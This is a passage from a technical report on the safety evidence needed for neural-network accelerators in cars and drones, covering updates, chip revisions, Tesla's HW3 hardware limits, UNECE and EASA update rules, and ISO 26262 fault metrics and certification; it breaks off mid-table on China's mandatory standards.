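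Drift correction can hide damage. If the drift law predicts a scaling factor of 1.75 after a day but the chip needs 2.5, something is probably broken, and the vehicle should not simply apply the factor and continue operating. But one dead column out of 256 changes the total by only about 0.4%, so engineers also need limits for individual columns.

A vehicle could also send doubtful cases to another processor. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) explores this in simulation by checking, for each input, whether a chip with known weaknesses is good enough. In a car, the backup processor would have to be fast enough for the worst case, when a dark, crowded street makes many images doubtful at once.

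### Drone flights

The flights with neuromorphic processors described here all used Loihi, a digital chip, so they provide little evidence about analog chips. *Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor* (Dupeyroux, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2020) reports the first flight with Loihi. A network of 35 neurons controlled only the thrust during landing, while conventional software processed the camera images.

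Paredes-Vallés and colleagues went much further in a 2024 *Science Robotics* paper. Their one-kilogram drone carried an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full images. A spiking network of 28,800 neurons on Loihi estimated the drone's motion from these signals, and a simple control layer turned the estimate into thrust and tilt commands about 200 times a second. The drone hovered, landed and flew sideways without an external positioning system. In benchmarks, each inference used 7 to 27 microjoules, thousands of times less than on a small NVIDIA computer, although that computer was not optimized for spiking networks.

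The drone's camera pointed straight down at a flat, motionless floor, in the same indoor space where the researchers had recorded the training data, and the drone did not have to avoid obstacles. At higher speeds, it flew sideways more slowly than commanded. In near-darkness, the motion estimates were too poor for it to land successfully. The researchers reported results for tracking, lighting and energy use, but no fault-injection tests or estimate of how often the system would fail in service.

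*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) describes a spiking flight controller that ran at 500 Hz on an ordinary microcontroller, but calls neuromorphic control an emerging technology. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2026) notes a lack of evaluations in which neuromorphic controllers run entirely on board.

In *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026) tested a drone flying among obstacles. In simulation, it reached its target in 45 to 48 of 48 trials at each of three speeds, about as often as with a conventional network. The real drone succeeded in seven of ten indoor flights and nine of ten outdoor flights. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the camera's narrow view and poor depth data. Nine successes in ten flights are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence.

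In these flights, Loihi was attached to a computer on the ground and received data by radio because it could not connect directly to the drone's onboard computer. An NVIDIA Orin on the drone ran the perception network. The experiment shows that a spiking network can guide a drone around obstacles, but a product built this way would lose its navigation whenever the radio link failed.

### Use in certified vehicles and aircraft

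No certified car or aircraft is known to run its neural network on an analog or neuromorphic chip. The most concrete plan is from Honda (2026), which announced in February that it would develop a car chip with the American company Mythic. Mythic (2026) claims that its analog technology is about 100 times as energy-efficient as digital AI chips, and aims for more than 100,000 TOPS, a hundred times the rating of NVIDIA's Thor. Mythic expects prototypes to be tested in vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s, with production to follow.

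Elektroniktidningen's *Honda undersöker analog AI för fordon* notes that Honda describes a research project and does not expressly promise a finished chip. It also reports that Mythic deals with variation by training each chip, with temperature and voltage among the inputs. If Honda's cars used this method, each would have its own trained model, so testing one car's network would not by itself show that another car's was safe.

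## Updating a network that is tied to a chip

Suppose a carmaker learns that its network misses people in dark coats at dusk. It adds thousands of images of such people to the training data and retrains the network, and the new version detects them. But the tests, proofs and fault measurements in the safety case describe the old network on a particular chip. Before the carmaker sends out the new network, its engineers must determine which of that evidence still holds and whether the cars already on the road can run the new network.

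### What can change, and what evidence goes with it

| Change | Possible in the field? | Evidence to redo | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Yes, if the chip reads them from rewritable memory | Accuracy tests, robustness proofs, comparison with the trained model, fault injection into the network | Proofs about the circuits, the chip's physical fault rates |
| Network structure | Yes, if the chip supports the new operators and has enough memory | As for weights, plus execution time, memory use and heat | As for weights |
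| Compiler or runtime software | Yes | Tests and proofs of the deployed network, execution time | Tests of the trained model |
| FPGA configuration | Often, if the vehicle can rewrite the stored file | Circuit verification, signal timing, configuration fault tests, tests of the deployed network | Tests of the trained model |
| The chip itself | No, only in a workshop | Everything measured on the old chip, including fault rates and diagnostic coverage | Tests of the trained model |

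New weights affect more than accuracy, because several safety mechanisms contain data that engineers derived from the old weights. If an update replaces the weights but keeps the old checksum totals, the chip will report faults on nearly every image. Outdated value limits and self-test images are harder to notice. Execution time can also change if the chip skips multiplications by zero and the new weights contain fewer zeros.

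A compiler update can change the deployed network even if the weights stay the same. Engineers can easily check for this by compiling the same network with the old and new versions and comparing the output files. If the files and the software that runs them on the chip are both identical, the deployed network has not changed. If either differs, engineers repeat the conversion tests.

On an FPGA, a small edit can move unrelated circuits, because the design tool that places the logic blocks and routes the wires may produce a different layout for the whole chip. Engineers therefore have to repeat the timing analysis for the entire circuit.

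### Networks wired into silicon

No update can change weights that a factory has wired into a chip. The clearest example from 2026 is the Llama chip from Taalas, which Bajic offers through a chatbot and an online service. AMD has since completed its purchase of Taalas, for up to $2.9 billion according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), but has not said which products will use the technology or when. None of the companies' published plans mention vehicles.

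The chip does allow limited changes through low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the fixed weights W alone and adds a correction from two much smaller matrices, A and B:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 needs 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many, but it can shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. That may or may not be enough to correct the dark-coat problem, and the carmaker would have to try it to find out. Adding an adapter also changes the deployed network, so it invalidates the same evidence as any other change of weights.

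Fixed weights cannot be overwritten, so the evidence about the network stays valid as long as the chip design and the surrounding software stay the same. But road conditions change, and the network's performance can decline without any fault in the chip. A network fixed in 2015, for example, would have had few electric scooters in its training images and would have performed worse on city streets as scooters became common. If an adapter cannot correct such a weakness, the carmaker has to restrict where the car may drive itself, add a second network on another chip, or replace the hardware.

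### Does a small change need only a small re-test?

In ordinary software, a small change often affects only one part of the system. If a programmer corrects the function that dims the headlights, and nothing else uses its results, engineers can show from the code that the brakes behave as before. This is rarely possible with a neural network, because most weights contribute to most outputs. Retraining typically changes all the weights slightly, and the effects add up. In a layer that sums 1,000 inputs of about 1, changing each weight by 0.0001 can move the sum by 0.1.

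Some updates leave part of a network unchanged. Many driving networks have a shared trunk and separate branches, such as one for traffic signs and one for pedestrians. If developers freeze the trunk and retrain only the sign branch, the pedestrian branch still computes the same function. The compiler may have rearranged the calculation, but engineers can check for this by comparing the pedestrian branch's outputs on the chip bit for bit before and after the update. They also have to check the branch's execution time and whether new outputs from the sign branch change how the planning software responds to pedestrians.

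Another exception is a change that engineers can prove moves no score by more than a small amount ε. As with converted networks, every image whose top score leads the next by more than 2ε then keeps its answer. After full retraining, the smallest ε that engineers can prove is normally far too large to be useful.

The average score is a poor substitute for this kind of argument. Suppose the old network makes 200 errors on 10,000 test frames and the update makes 180. Comparing the two frame by frame gives:

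| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old network right** | 9,720 | 80 |
| **Old network wrong** | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.2%. The new network corrects 100 of the old network's errors but gets 80 frames wrong that the old one got right, and these make up 44% of its 180 errors. If these frames are typical, each car, with a camera recording 30 frames a second, will get about 860 frames wrong every hour that the old network would have got right.

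The improvement is uncertain. On 180 frames, one network is right and the other is wrong. If each network were equally likely to be right on any one of these frames, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 80 would occur about 16% of the time. With the same proportions, reaching the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would take about 17,000 independent frames. Engineers don't need a significance test for the 80 broken frames, because they can look at each one.

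The errors they find there matter more than the total, since a few newly missed pedestrians can outweigh the whole gain, as they can after a conversion. New errors can also surprise a driver who supervises the system. The driver learns where it tends to fail, and may pay less attention at a junction that it has handled well for a year.

Refusing every update that breaks anything would be a mistake too, since it would leave the 100 old errors uncorrected. A workable rule might allow no new failures in a list of critical scenes, require that no safety-related category gets worse, and have someone review the rest. Developers can also train the updated network to make fewer new errors. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues call these errors negative flips and propose giving extra weight to examples the old network classified correctly.

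### Checking an update before and during release

Regression testing repeats a fixed collection of tests after each change, including scenes that earlier versions got wrong. It is the natural way to find the 80 broken frames, but its scores become less reliable as a team reuses the collection to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good candidates, each expected to make 180 errors, and releases the one with the best score. If their errors were independent, the winner would make about 25 fewer errors than expected through luck alone. A team can avoid this by keeping a separate set of images that it uses only for the final decision.

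Shadow running helps with unfamiliar scenes. The old network keeps control of the car while the new one runs alongside it, and the car records where they disagree. If 10,000 cars do this for an hour a day, they collect 300,000 hours in a month. If the new network has no serious failures in that time, engineers can be 95% confident that its serious failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours, provided the hours are independent and representative.

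Shadow running can miss failures, however. If the old and new networks both fail to detect a man in a dark coat, their outputs match and the car records nothing. The new network is also tested only in situations that the old one's driving has led to. Shadow running needs spare computing power, memory and cooling, which an older car may not have, and it introduces a risk if the second network slows down the first.

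In a staged release, the carmaker sends the update to a small share of its cars and waits before sending it to the rest. This limits the damage from common failures but reveals little about rare ones. For example, if a failure occurs once in a million hours of driving, a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day will encounter it about once a day after the full release. If 1% of those cars test the update for a week first, they drive 70,000 hours in total and have about a 7% chance of encountering the failure.

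**Secure loading and rollback.** The manufacturer signs the update cryptographically, and the vehicle checks the signature before installing it. A valid signature proves who issued the file and that nobody has altered it, but not that the network performs well or suits the chip. The signed package should therefore contain the weights, scaling factors, compiled program, checksums and a list of the hardware revisions they fit. Many devices keep two copies of their software. Such a device writes the new version over the inactive copy, restarts, runs its self-tests, and returns to the old copy if they fail.

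Devices often store a counter that rejects earlier releases, which prevents an attacker from installing an old version with a known flaw but also blocks legitimate rollback. The manufacturer can wait to advance the counter until the new version has proved reliable. But a bad network may pass every self-test and fail only weeks later, so the manufacturer also needs a way to reissue the old network under a new version number.

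### The ceiling set by installed hardware

Later networks also have to fit the chip already in the car. Some of Tesla's did not fit its older driving computers. In October 2016, Tesla said that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, according to UA.News' *Musk backs discount for Tesla owners transferring driver-assistance package* (2026). Tesla later replaced the computers in many of those cars with a newer one, Hardware 3 (HW3). When HW3 came out in 2019, the company again said that its new cars had the hardware they would need for autonomous driving, and many owners paid in advance for a software package called Full Self-Driving (FSD).

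Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded in January 2025 that HW3 cars with FSD would probably need a new computer, according to Quartz (2026). On April 22, 2026, Musk said that HW3 could not drive without supervision. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that this affects millions of cars built from early 2019 to early 2023. The electric-vehicle site Electrek estimates that about 4 million owners have HW3, though not all of them bought FSD.

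Musk named memory bandwidth as the bottleneck, as Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* (2026) reports from the call. Hardwareluxx's *Musk nennt vermeintlichen Grund für Beschränkung in Teslas Fahrassistenzrechner HW3* (2026) lists the specifications. HW3 has two identical chips with separate power supplies, each rated at about 72 TOPS and up to 68 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. At 30 inferences a second, a chip can load at most

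68 / 30 ≈ 2.3 gigabytes

per inference, and the weights have to share this with camera data and intermediate results. More efficient code can reduce the traffic but cannot raise the limit.

At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk added that HW3 achieves only about an eighth of the effective bandwidth of its successor, HW4, while Tesla had expected a third. He blamed a bug in a circuit block that another company had designed. If his figures are correct, HW3 delivers three-eighths of the bandwidth Tesla had counted on. If Tesla had planned on the full 68 gigabytes per second, about 25 would remain, or 0.85 gigabytes per inference. The bug would be a systematic fault that limits which networks can run in time, and no test of the network's accuracy could reveal it.

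HW3 cars had been stuck at around software version 12.6 since early 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gives HW3 owners another massive update*. In 2026, Tesla gave them a reduced version called FSD v14 Lite, first in the United States and South Korea. Drivers still have to watch the road and be ready to take over. On November 21, newer cars began receiving version 15, which also requires supervision. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

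Tesla has offered owners upgrades without firm terms. In April, it offered people who had bought FSD either a discount on a new car with HW4 or a retrofit of the computer and cameras. Musk said the retrofits would need many small production lines because service centres would be too slow, but gave no date for building them. In October, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about free upgrades but answered lower-ranked ones. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk agreed in December that owners could transfer FSD to a new car and get a discount, without giving an amount, a start date or conditions.

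In *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't*, Stumpf describes how owner Mike Gapinski fitted a 2022 Model 3 with new cameras and an HW4 computer from another Tesla. The car drives but still showed some error codes. The evidence for a factory-built HW4 car does not simply carry over to this retrofit, because the computer has a different position, power supply and cooling in the old car, and the new cameras may capture the road from slightly different angles.

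The Lite version raises a similar problem. A smaller network made for an older chip is a different network, even if developers trained it to imitate the larger one, so version 15's safety record is little evidence that the smaller one is safe. The smaller network may also push the hardware closer to its limits. Stumpf mentions that owners suspect v14 Lite of making HW3 computers overheat. In general, a developer who runs out of computing power can split a network across both chips of a computer like this, but then neither chip is a backup for the other.

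### New chip revisions and the end of production

A chip can change while its product name stays the same. The maker may correct a design error, move production to another factory or adopt a newer version of a bought-in circuit block. Engineers at the Chinese chipmaker Novosense say in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026) that each of these changes requires an assessment of its effect on the control unit and on the vehicle's safety argument.

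Part of that assessment is straightforward for a deployed network that uses only integers, because the old and new chip revisions should give identical outputs for the same compiled file. A single unexplained difference is a reason to stop. Floating-point networks are harder to check because the order of additions may change, which can alter the outputs. For both kinds of network, matching outputs don't show the new revision's sensitivity to radiation or its timing in a hot car. Those need separate measurements.

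Cars often stay on the road for 15 years or more, longer than many chips stay in production. Before production ends, a carmaker can place a final order for spares. If 0.3% of the driving computers in a million cars fail each year for 12 years, it would need 36,000 spares. If it orders too few, later repairs will require a different chip, and the network will have to be converted for that chip and tested on it.

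Chips can outlast the tools used to program them. If the current compiler no longer supports an old chip, developers have to keep the old compiler, and a computer that can run it, to make any fixes. They also need working samples of every hardware revision for testing. Three revisions and four software versions still in use make 12 combinations, and a test of one does not automatically cover the others.

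### Rules for updating cars

The main international rule is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It applies in countries that use type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation defines software as "digital data and instruction", which is broad enough to include a network's weights. A retrained network is therefore a software update even if the program code has not changed.

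The regulation mostly governs how the carmaker manages updates. The carmaker needs a certificate for its update management system, valid for at most three years. It has to identify every software version and the relevant hardware, find out which other systems an update might affect, and record the update's purpose and the results of its checks. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the car must not be drivable during installation. After a failed update, the car has to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

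For each update that adds or alters functions, the carmaker has to consider whether:

- entries in the approval documents need changing
- existing test results no longer cover the vehicle
- the changed functions affect its type approval

The point about test results is the difficult one to apply to a retrained network. Strictly speaking, every test of the old network's perception is out of date. But an approval test may involve only a few braking or lane-keeping manoeuvres, and the new network may well pass them all despite its 80 new errors. The regulation does not say how many cases that the old network got right the new one may get wrong, so the carmaker judges this first, and the authority can inspect its records.

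If an update affects an approved system, the carmaker needs an extension of the approval or a new one under the regulation for that system. For driver assistance, that regulation is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which has chapters on software identification and on extending an approval. A software identification number for each regulation links the software versions in the car to what the authority approved. In November 2025, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a revision of the rules for these numbers, recorded in *UN R156* (2025).

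In the EU, Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types if the manufacturer's updates affect approved characteristics after registration. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, it has applied since July 2026 to all new complete vehicles that receive such updates, including those of older types.

Hardware changes are difficult to handle under this system because cars already on the road and those leaving the factory may need different software. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would let carmakers apply for separate approvals for the two groups when hardware changes during production. They could also extend an approval to update registered cars after production ends. The responsible working group discussed the proposal in September but did not adopt it.

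ISO 24089, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for the engineering behind updates. It covers the organisation, the update package, the servers that distribute the package and the vehicle functions needed to install it. A UNECE proposal from 2025 maps the standard's contents to the requirements of Regulation 156, so following the standard can help a carmaker show compliance. Neither the standard nor the regulation provides an acceptance test for a retrained network.

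### Changes to an approved aircraft design

Aviation authorities classify a change before deciding who approves it. Under EU rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects its airworthiness. All other changes are major. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves most major changes, but it can authorise a design organisation to approve minor ones itself. American rules make a similar distinction.

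Under EASA's guidance, a change to executable code at the two strictest software levels, A and B, also counts as major if a failure could have serious effects. The guidance makes an exception for changing a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. This exception makes sense only if the software is known to work for every value in the range. It should therefore not cover retraining a network, even though weights are parameters and each may stay between −1 and 1. Nobody has verified a network for every combination of weights in that range, and most combinations would produce nonsense.

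Under the guidance, deep changes to the code of level C software count as major. One example is the re-engineering that comes with a new processor. Moving a network to a different accelerator could easily count as major too.

Classifying a change as major determines who reviews it, but not how much testing it needs. In the development process that Cima and colleagues describe, data management comes before training, conversion and verification on the final hardware. New training data therefore means revisiting nearly the whole process, while a new compiler version means revisiting only the steps from conversion onwards.

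### Who has to approve a retrained network today

| Vehicle | Approval before release |
|---|---|
| Car in a country that applies Regulation 156 | The approval authority, if the update affects an approved system; otherwise the carmaker decides |
| Car in the United States | No federal approval, because carmakers certify their own vehicles; the road safety agency NHTSA can order a recall afterwards |
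| Car in China | The industry ministry, if an online update adds or changes automated driving functions |
| Certified aircraft or drone in the EU | EASA for most major changes, an approved design organisation for minor ones |
| Drone flying under an operational authorisation in the EU | The national aviation authority, if the update significantly changes the operation or the safety measures listed in the authorisation |

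Approval can also depend on the chip. In November 2026, the Dutch authority RDW, which handles Tesla's European approval, cleared an update to Tesla's driver assistance, but only for cars with HW4 or later. Before owners of HW3 cars in the Netherlands can get the update, Tesla must finish a version that fits their computer and RDW must then approve it.

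## Road vehicle standards and chip testing

An approval authority tests whole vehicles and rarely opens the driving computer. Most of what it knows about the accelerator chip comes from documents that the carmaker and its suppliers prepare to industry standards. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Carmakers often write them into supply contracts, so a chip maker that ignores them has few customers.

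### Which standard covers which failure

ISO 26262 covers computer malfunctions, so it applies if the man in the dark coat scored 0.31 because of a flipped bit or a conversion error. If he scored 0.31 because the network was too weak, nothing malfunctioned, and ISO 21448 applies instead.

ISO 26262's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018) covers hardware, including ASICs and FPGAs. It excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. Part 5 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults. ISO 26262 has no such targets for systematic faults, because nobody can give a failure rate for an undiscovered design error. Instead, it requires traceable requirements, reviews, tests and checks on software tools. A program that converts networks for the chip is one of these tools if a mistake in it could go unnoticed, and the developer then has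 to qualify it or check its output, for example by comparing the chip's outputs with the trained model's.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2026), the draft of a new edition, explains how to apply the standard's other parts to semiconductors. It is informative only and allows for other interpretations that may also meet the requirements. A chip maker that advertises compliance with Part 11 has therefore followed optional guidance.

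ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. When they know of a dangerous scenario, they change the system, perhaps by adding training images or a radar, or by limiting the car's speed at dusk. To find unknown scenarios, they have to drive, simulate and search. The standard has no levels like the ASILs and no universal limit on risk, so the carmaker chooses an acceptance criterion and justifies it. If the criterion is less than one dangerous miss in 10 million hours, showing with 95% confidence that the car meets it by driving alone takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous miss.

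ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. It covers training data, safety requirements, testing, retraining and the software that developers use to build networks. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so developers have to build a safety argument for each project. Its published scope includes random hardware errors in AI elements, systematic errors and wrong outputs, but the document does not cover deep neural networks in detail. Developers still have to choose and defend a limit on how often an 8-bit chip may disagree with the trained model.

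UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition came out in 2023, covers the safety case for a complete autonomous vehicle. It prescribes no particular test or acceptable accident rate. A developer might, for example, support the claim that a car detects pedestrians at dusk partly with results from running images on the final chip. An independent assessor looks for gaps in such arguments. The developer also has to choose indicators that would reveal after release that a claim is wrong, such as how often the radar detects a pedestrian whom the camera network missed.

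Several of these documents are under revision. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of the new hardware part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), so voting ends in early January 2027. Part 11 is at an earlier stage, and ISO closed comments on its second working draft in March 2026. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would appear in 2027 and adapt the software part to machine learning. ISO also plans to revise ISO/PAS 8800.

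### Three numbers for hardware faults

Part 5 judges hardware by how often its faults could violate a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the car must not swerve out of its lane". It distinguishes these dangerous faults by what stands in their way:

- A single-point fault occurs in a circuit that has no safety mechanism.
- A residual fault occurs in a protected circuit, but the mechanism misses it.
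- A latent fault goes unnoticed and does no harm until a second fault occurs. An example is a broken comparator in a lockstep processor.

The single-point fault metric is the share of the total fault rate that remains after subtracting single-point and residual faults:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total rate

The latent fault metric leaves those faults out and measures how many of the others could stay hidden:

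latent fault metric = 1 − latent rate / (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)

The total includes only hardware that matters for safety. The third number is the failure-rate target, which limits how often random hardware faults may violate the safety goal, averaged over the vehicle's life. The 2018 edition gives these values:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
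| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| Failure rate | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

The values for ASIL B are recommendations, and ASIL A has none.

If an accelerator has 500 FIT of dangerous faults, safety mechanisms with 99% diagnostic coverage miss 5 FIT, and those with 90% coverage miss 50 FIT. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, that means one missed fault every 200 days at 99% coverage and every 20 days at 90%.

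The other two metrics depend on the safety mechanisms' own faults. Suppose these faults add 100 FIT and are harmless by themselves, and that start-up tests find 60% of them. If the mechanisms also report every fault they catch, the only latent faults are the 40 FIT that the start-up tests miss.

| | 99% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangerous faults | 5 FIT | 50 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | 1 − 5/600 = 99.2% | 1 − 50/600 = 91.7% |
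| Latent fault metric | 1 − 40/595 = 93.3% | 1 − 40/550 = 92.7% |
| Strictest level whose values it meets | ASIL D | ASIL B |

At 90% coverage, the chip stays below the 100 FIT limit for ASIL C but falls short of the 97% that ASIL C requires. At 99% coverage but without start-up tests, the latent fault metric would drop to 83.2%, which is enough for ASIL C but not for ASIL D.

Latent faults matter because they accumulate. If nobody tests the mechanisms, the chance that one has failed after 10,000 hours of driving is about 0.1%. In the worst case, a failed mechanism lets through all 495 FIT the mechanisms normally catch, so the average car's failure rate is by then about 0.5 FIT higher.

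The failure-rate target applies to everything that serves the safety goal, combined. If an accelerator accounts for 5 of the 10 FIT, only 5 remain for the cameras, the power supply, the wiring and the steering electronics.

The failure rate is also less certain than the percentages. Engineers take basic fault rates from reliability handbooks, radiation tests and chips that customers returned, and these sources can disagree widely. If all faults are three times as frequent as estimated, both percentages stay the same, but the rate of missed faults rises from 5 to 15 FIT and the chip alone exceeds the ASIL D limit.

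### How a chip maker produces the evidence

The work starts with a failure analysis. Engineers go through the chip block by block, list how each block can fail, estimate how often this happens and note which mechanism would catch it. For the accelerator with 500 FIT, the result might look like this:

| Block | Dangerous faults | Coverage | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | 300 FIT | 99.8% | 0.6 FIT |
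| Multipliers | 120 FIT | 98% | 2.4 FIT |
| Control circuits | 60 FIT | 98% | 1.2 FIT |
| External connections | 20 FIT | 96% | 0.8 FIT |
| Whole chip | 500 FIT | 99% | 5.0 FIT |

The multipliers account for almost half of the missed faults, so a designer who wants a safety margin would improve their protection first.

**Gate-level fault injection.** Many coverage figures start as estimates. To check them, engineers simulate the chip after design software has translated the circuit description into individual logic gates. For a sample of the gates, they force one output at a time to 0 or 1 and record whether the fault is harmless, caught or missed. If the safety mechanisms catch 992 of 1,000 dangerous faults, the measured coverage is 99.2%, but the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be below 99%. Testing 10,000 dangerous faults reduces the margin to about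 0.2 points.

The simulated chip also has to run a particular network, and its maker usually doesn't know which networks customers will use. In the study of Arm's Ethos-U55, the most vulnerable blocks changed with the application. A coverage figure measured with a standard image classifier may therefore be too high or too low for a customer's pedestrian detector.

**Stress tests.** AEC-Q100 is a set of tests from the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry group, to check whether chips wear out or break too early. The chip maker runs some samples at high temperature, cycles others between heat and cold, exposes some to hot, humid air and applies static electricity to the pins of others. A chip's grade indicates the range of air temperatures in which it must work, which is −40 to 105 °C for Grade 2 and −40 to 125 °C for Grade 1.

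These tests cannot prove a very low failure rate. The high-temperature test normally runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours and allows no failures. A pass gives 231,000 chip-hours without a failure, which shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate at that temperature is below about 13,000 FIT. Even if the heat ages the chips 100 times as fast as normal use does, the upper limit for normal use is still about 130 FIT.

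Chip makers test their own parts and show customers the results. The council does not certify chips, even those that companies advertise as "AEC-Q100 certified."

**Production tests.** A machine in the factory tests every chip. Designers connect the chip's flip-flops into long chains so that the machine can load a test pattern through them and read out the response. Some of the same circuits later run the self-tests in the car.

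The maker also writes a safety manual, which tells customers which mechanisms to switch on, how often to run the self-tests and how quickly the rest of the computer must react to an alarm. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the department that did the work but who may work for the same company. Many makers hire an outside inspection company anyway, because customers tend to trust its verdict more.

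### Chips developed for an unknown car

Most companies develop an accelerator as a safety element out of context rather than for a single car model, which means they assume how customers will use the chip and design it for that use. The assumptions might cover the ASIL, temperature range, reaction time to an alarm and the equipment that monitors the chip. The chip's metrics are valid only where the assumptions hold.

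The November 2026 article by 董 in a Chinese car-industry newspaper gives an example from engineers at the chipmaker Novosense. A safety manual assumes that the chip is monitored by an external watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm or restarts the chip when the chip's regular signals stop. The customer instead uses the chip's internal watchdog and disables the check that the program carries out its steps in the right order. The chipmaker's calculated metrics then no longer apply.

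An internal watchdog may share a clock or power supply with the circuits it monitors and fail together with them. If this change cuts the coverage of the accelerator's control circuits from 98% to 60%, the safety mechanisms miss 24 FIT of faults in those circuits instead of 1.2, and 27.8 FIT in the whole chip. The single-point fault metric falls to 95.4%, so the same chip that met ASIL D in its maker's analysis meets only ASIL B in this car.

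Other assumptions can fail without anyone changing the design. For example, a manual may be written for vehicles that run a start-up test before every journey, while a robotaxi may run for days without a restart.

According to Novosense's engineers, the chip maker proves that the chip meets its ASIL under the stated assumptions. The supplier that builds the computer proves that those assumptions hold in that computer, and the carmaker proves that the vehicle meets its safety goals. The companies can set out these responsibilities in a contract called a development interface agreement. Xi Wenxia, a chip-safety expert at a Shenzhen company, adds in the same article that carmakers and suppliers should check each assumption against the real system, if necessary by injecting faults, instead of just confirming that all the documents are there.

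Disputes often arise when a customer puts an ASIL C chip into an ASIL D computer. This can be acceptable if the customer adds the missing protection and proves that it works. One way to do this is ASIL decomposition, which splits a requirement between independent parts. For example, two ASIL B channels can together meet an ASIL D requirement if either can prevent the hazard alone. The combined hardware must still meet the ASIL D fault metrics. Two identical accelerators running the same network are generally not independent enough, because they have the same systematic faults.

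### What a certificate for an accelerator covers

The Hailo-8, from the Israeli company Hailo, is a 26-TOPS accelerator for driver-assistance computers. Semiconductor Engineering describes how Hailo and the design-software company Cadence developed it for ASIL B. They estimated the fault metrics early from an older design, created memory protection that takes up much less area than ECC, and minimised duplicated calculations. Before freezing the design, they corrected the defects that fault injection revealed. An external certification organisation reviewed the safety concept and found no gaps.

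That review took place at the end of the architecture phase, before the engineers completed the detailed design. The article calls the Hailo-8 "compliant" with ASIL B but does not mention a certificate for the finished chip or give its fault metrics. It also presents the project largely from the viewpoint of Cadence, which sells the tools involved. A carmaker would need to see the safety manual, the failure analysis and any final assessment before relying on the claim.

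A safety certificate can give a chip different ratings for different types of fault. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD assessed Xavier, an earlier NVIDIA car chip, at ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL C for random hardware faults. The first rating concerns how carefully NVIDIA developed the chip, and the second how well the chip handles physical failures. Advertising that mentioned only the ASIL D rating would be true but misleading, because ASIL C is a lower level.

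NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory that an American accreditation board has approved for work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, among other standards. The accreditation covers the laboratory's competence and does not certify any chip or driving function. The laboratory inspects products that NVIDIA's partners build on NVIDIA's platform, so NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the results.

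An accelerator with ASIL D ratings for both kinds of fault does not by itself make the driving function ASIL D. The customer also has to meet the chip's assumptions of use, and the conversion program, operating system, cameras, brakes and steering need evidence of their own. Even if all of them meet ASIL D, the network may still give the man in the dark coat a score of 0.31. If the car then hits him, the chip's certificate remains valid, because the chip computed the score correctly and ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance.

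An ASIL D function does not always need an ASIL D accelerator. ISO 26262 allows a design that uses a chip with no ASIL if an independent ASIL D monitor catches every dangerous output. This works well when the monitor can apply a simple rule, such as a limit on how sharply the car may steer at a given speed. It works poorly for perception, because the monitor would have to be an excellent pedestrian detector itself to reliably tell when the network had missed a pedestrian.

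### China makes the documents compulsory

China is turning part of this voluntary practice into law through three mandatory national standards. Li (2026) gives the starting date for driver assistance in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, and SESEC gives the other two dates in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* and *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*.

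| Standard | What it covers | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
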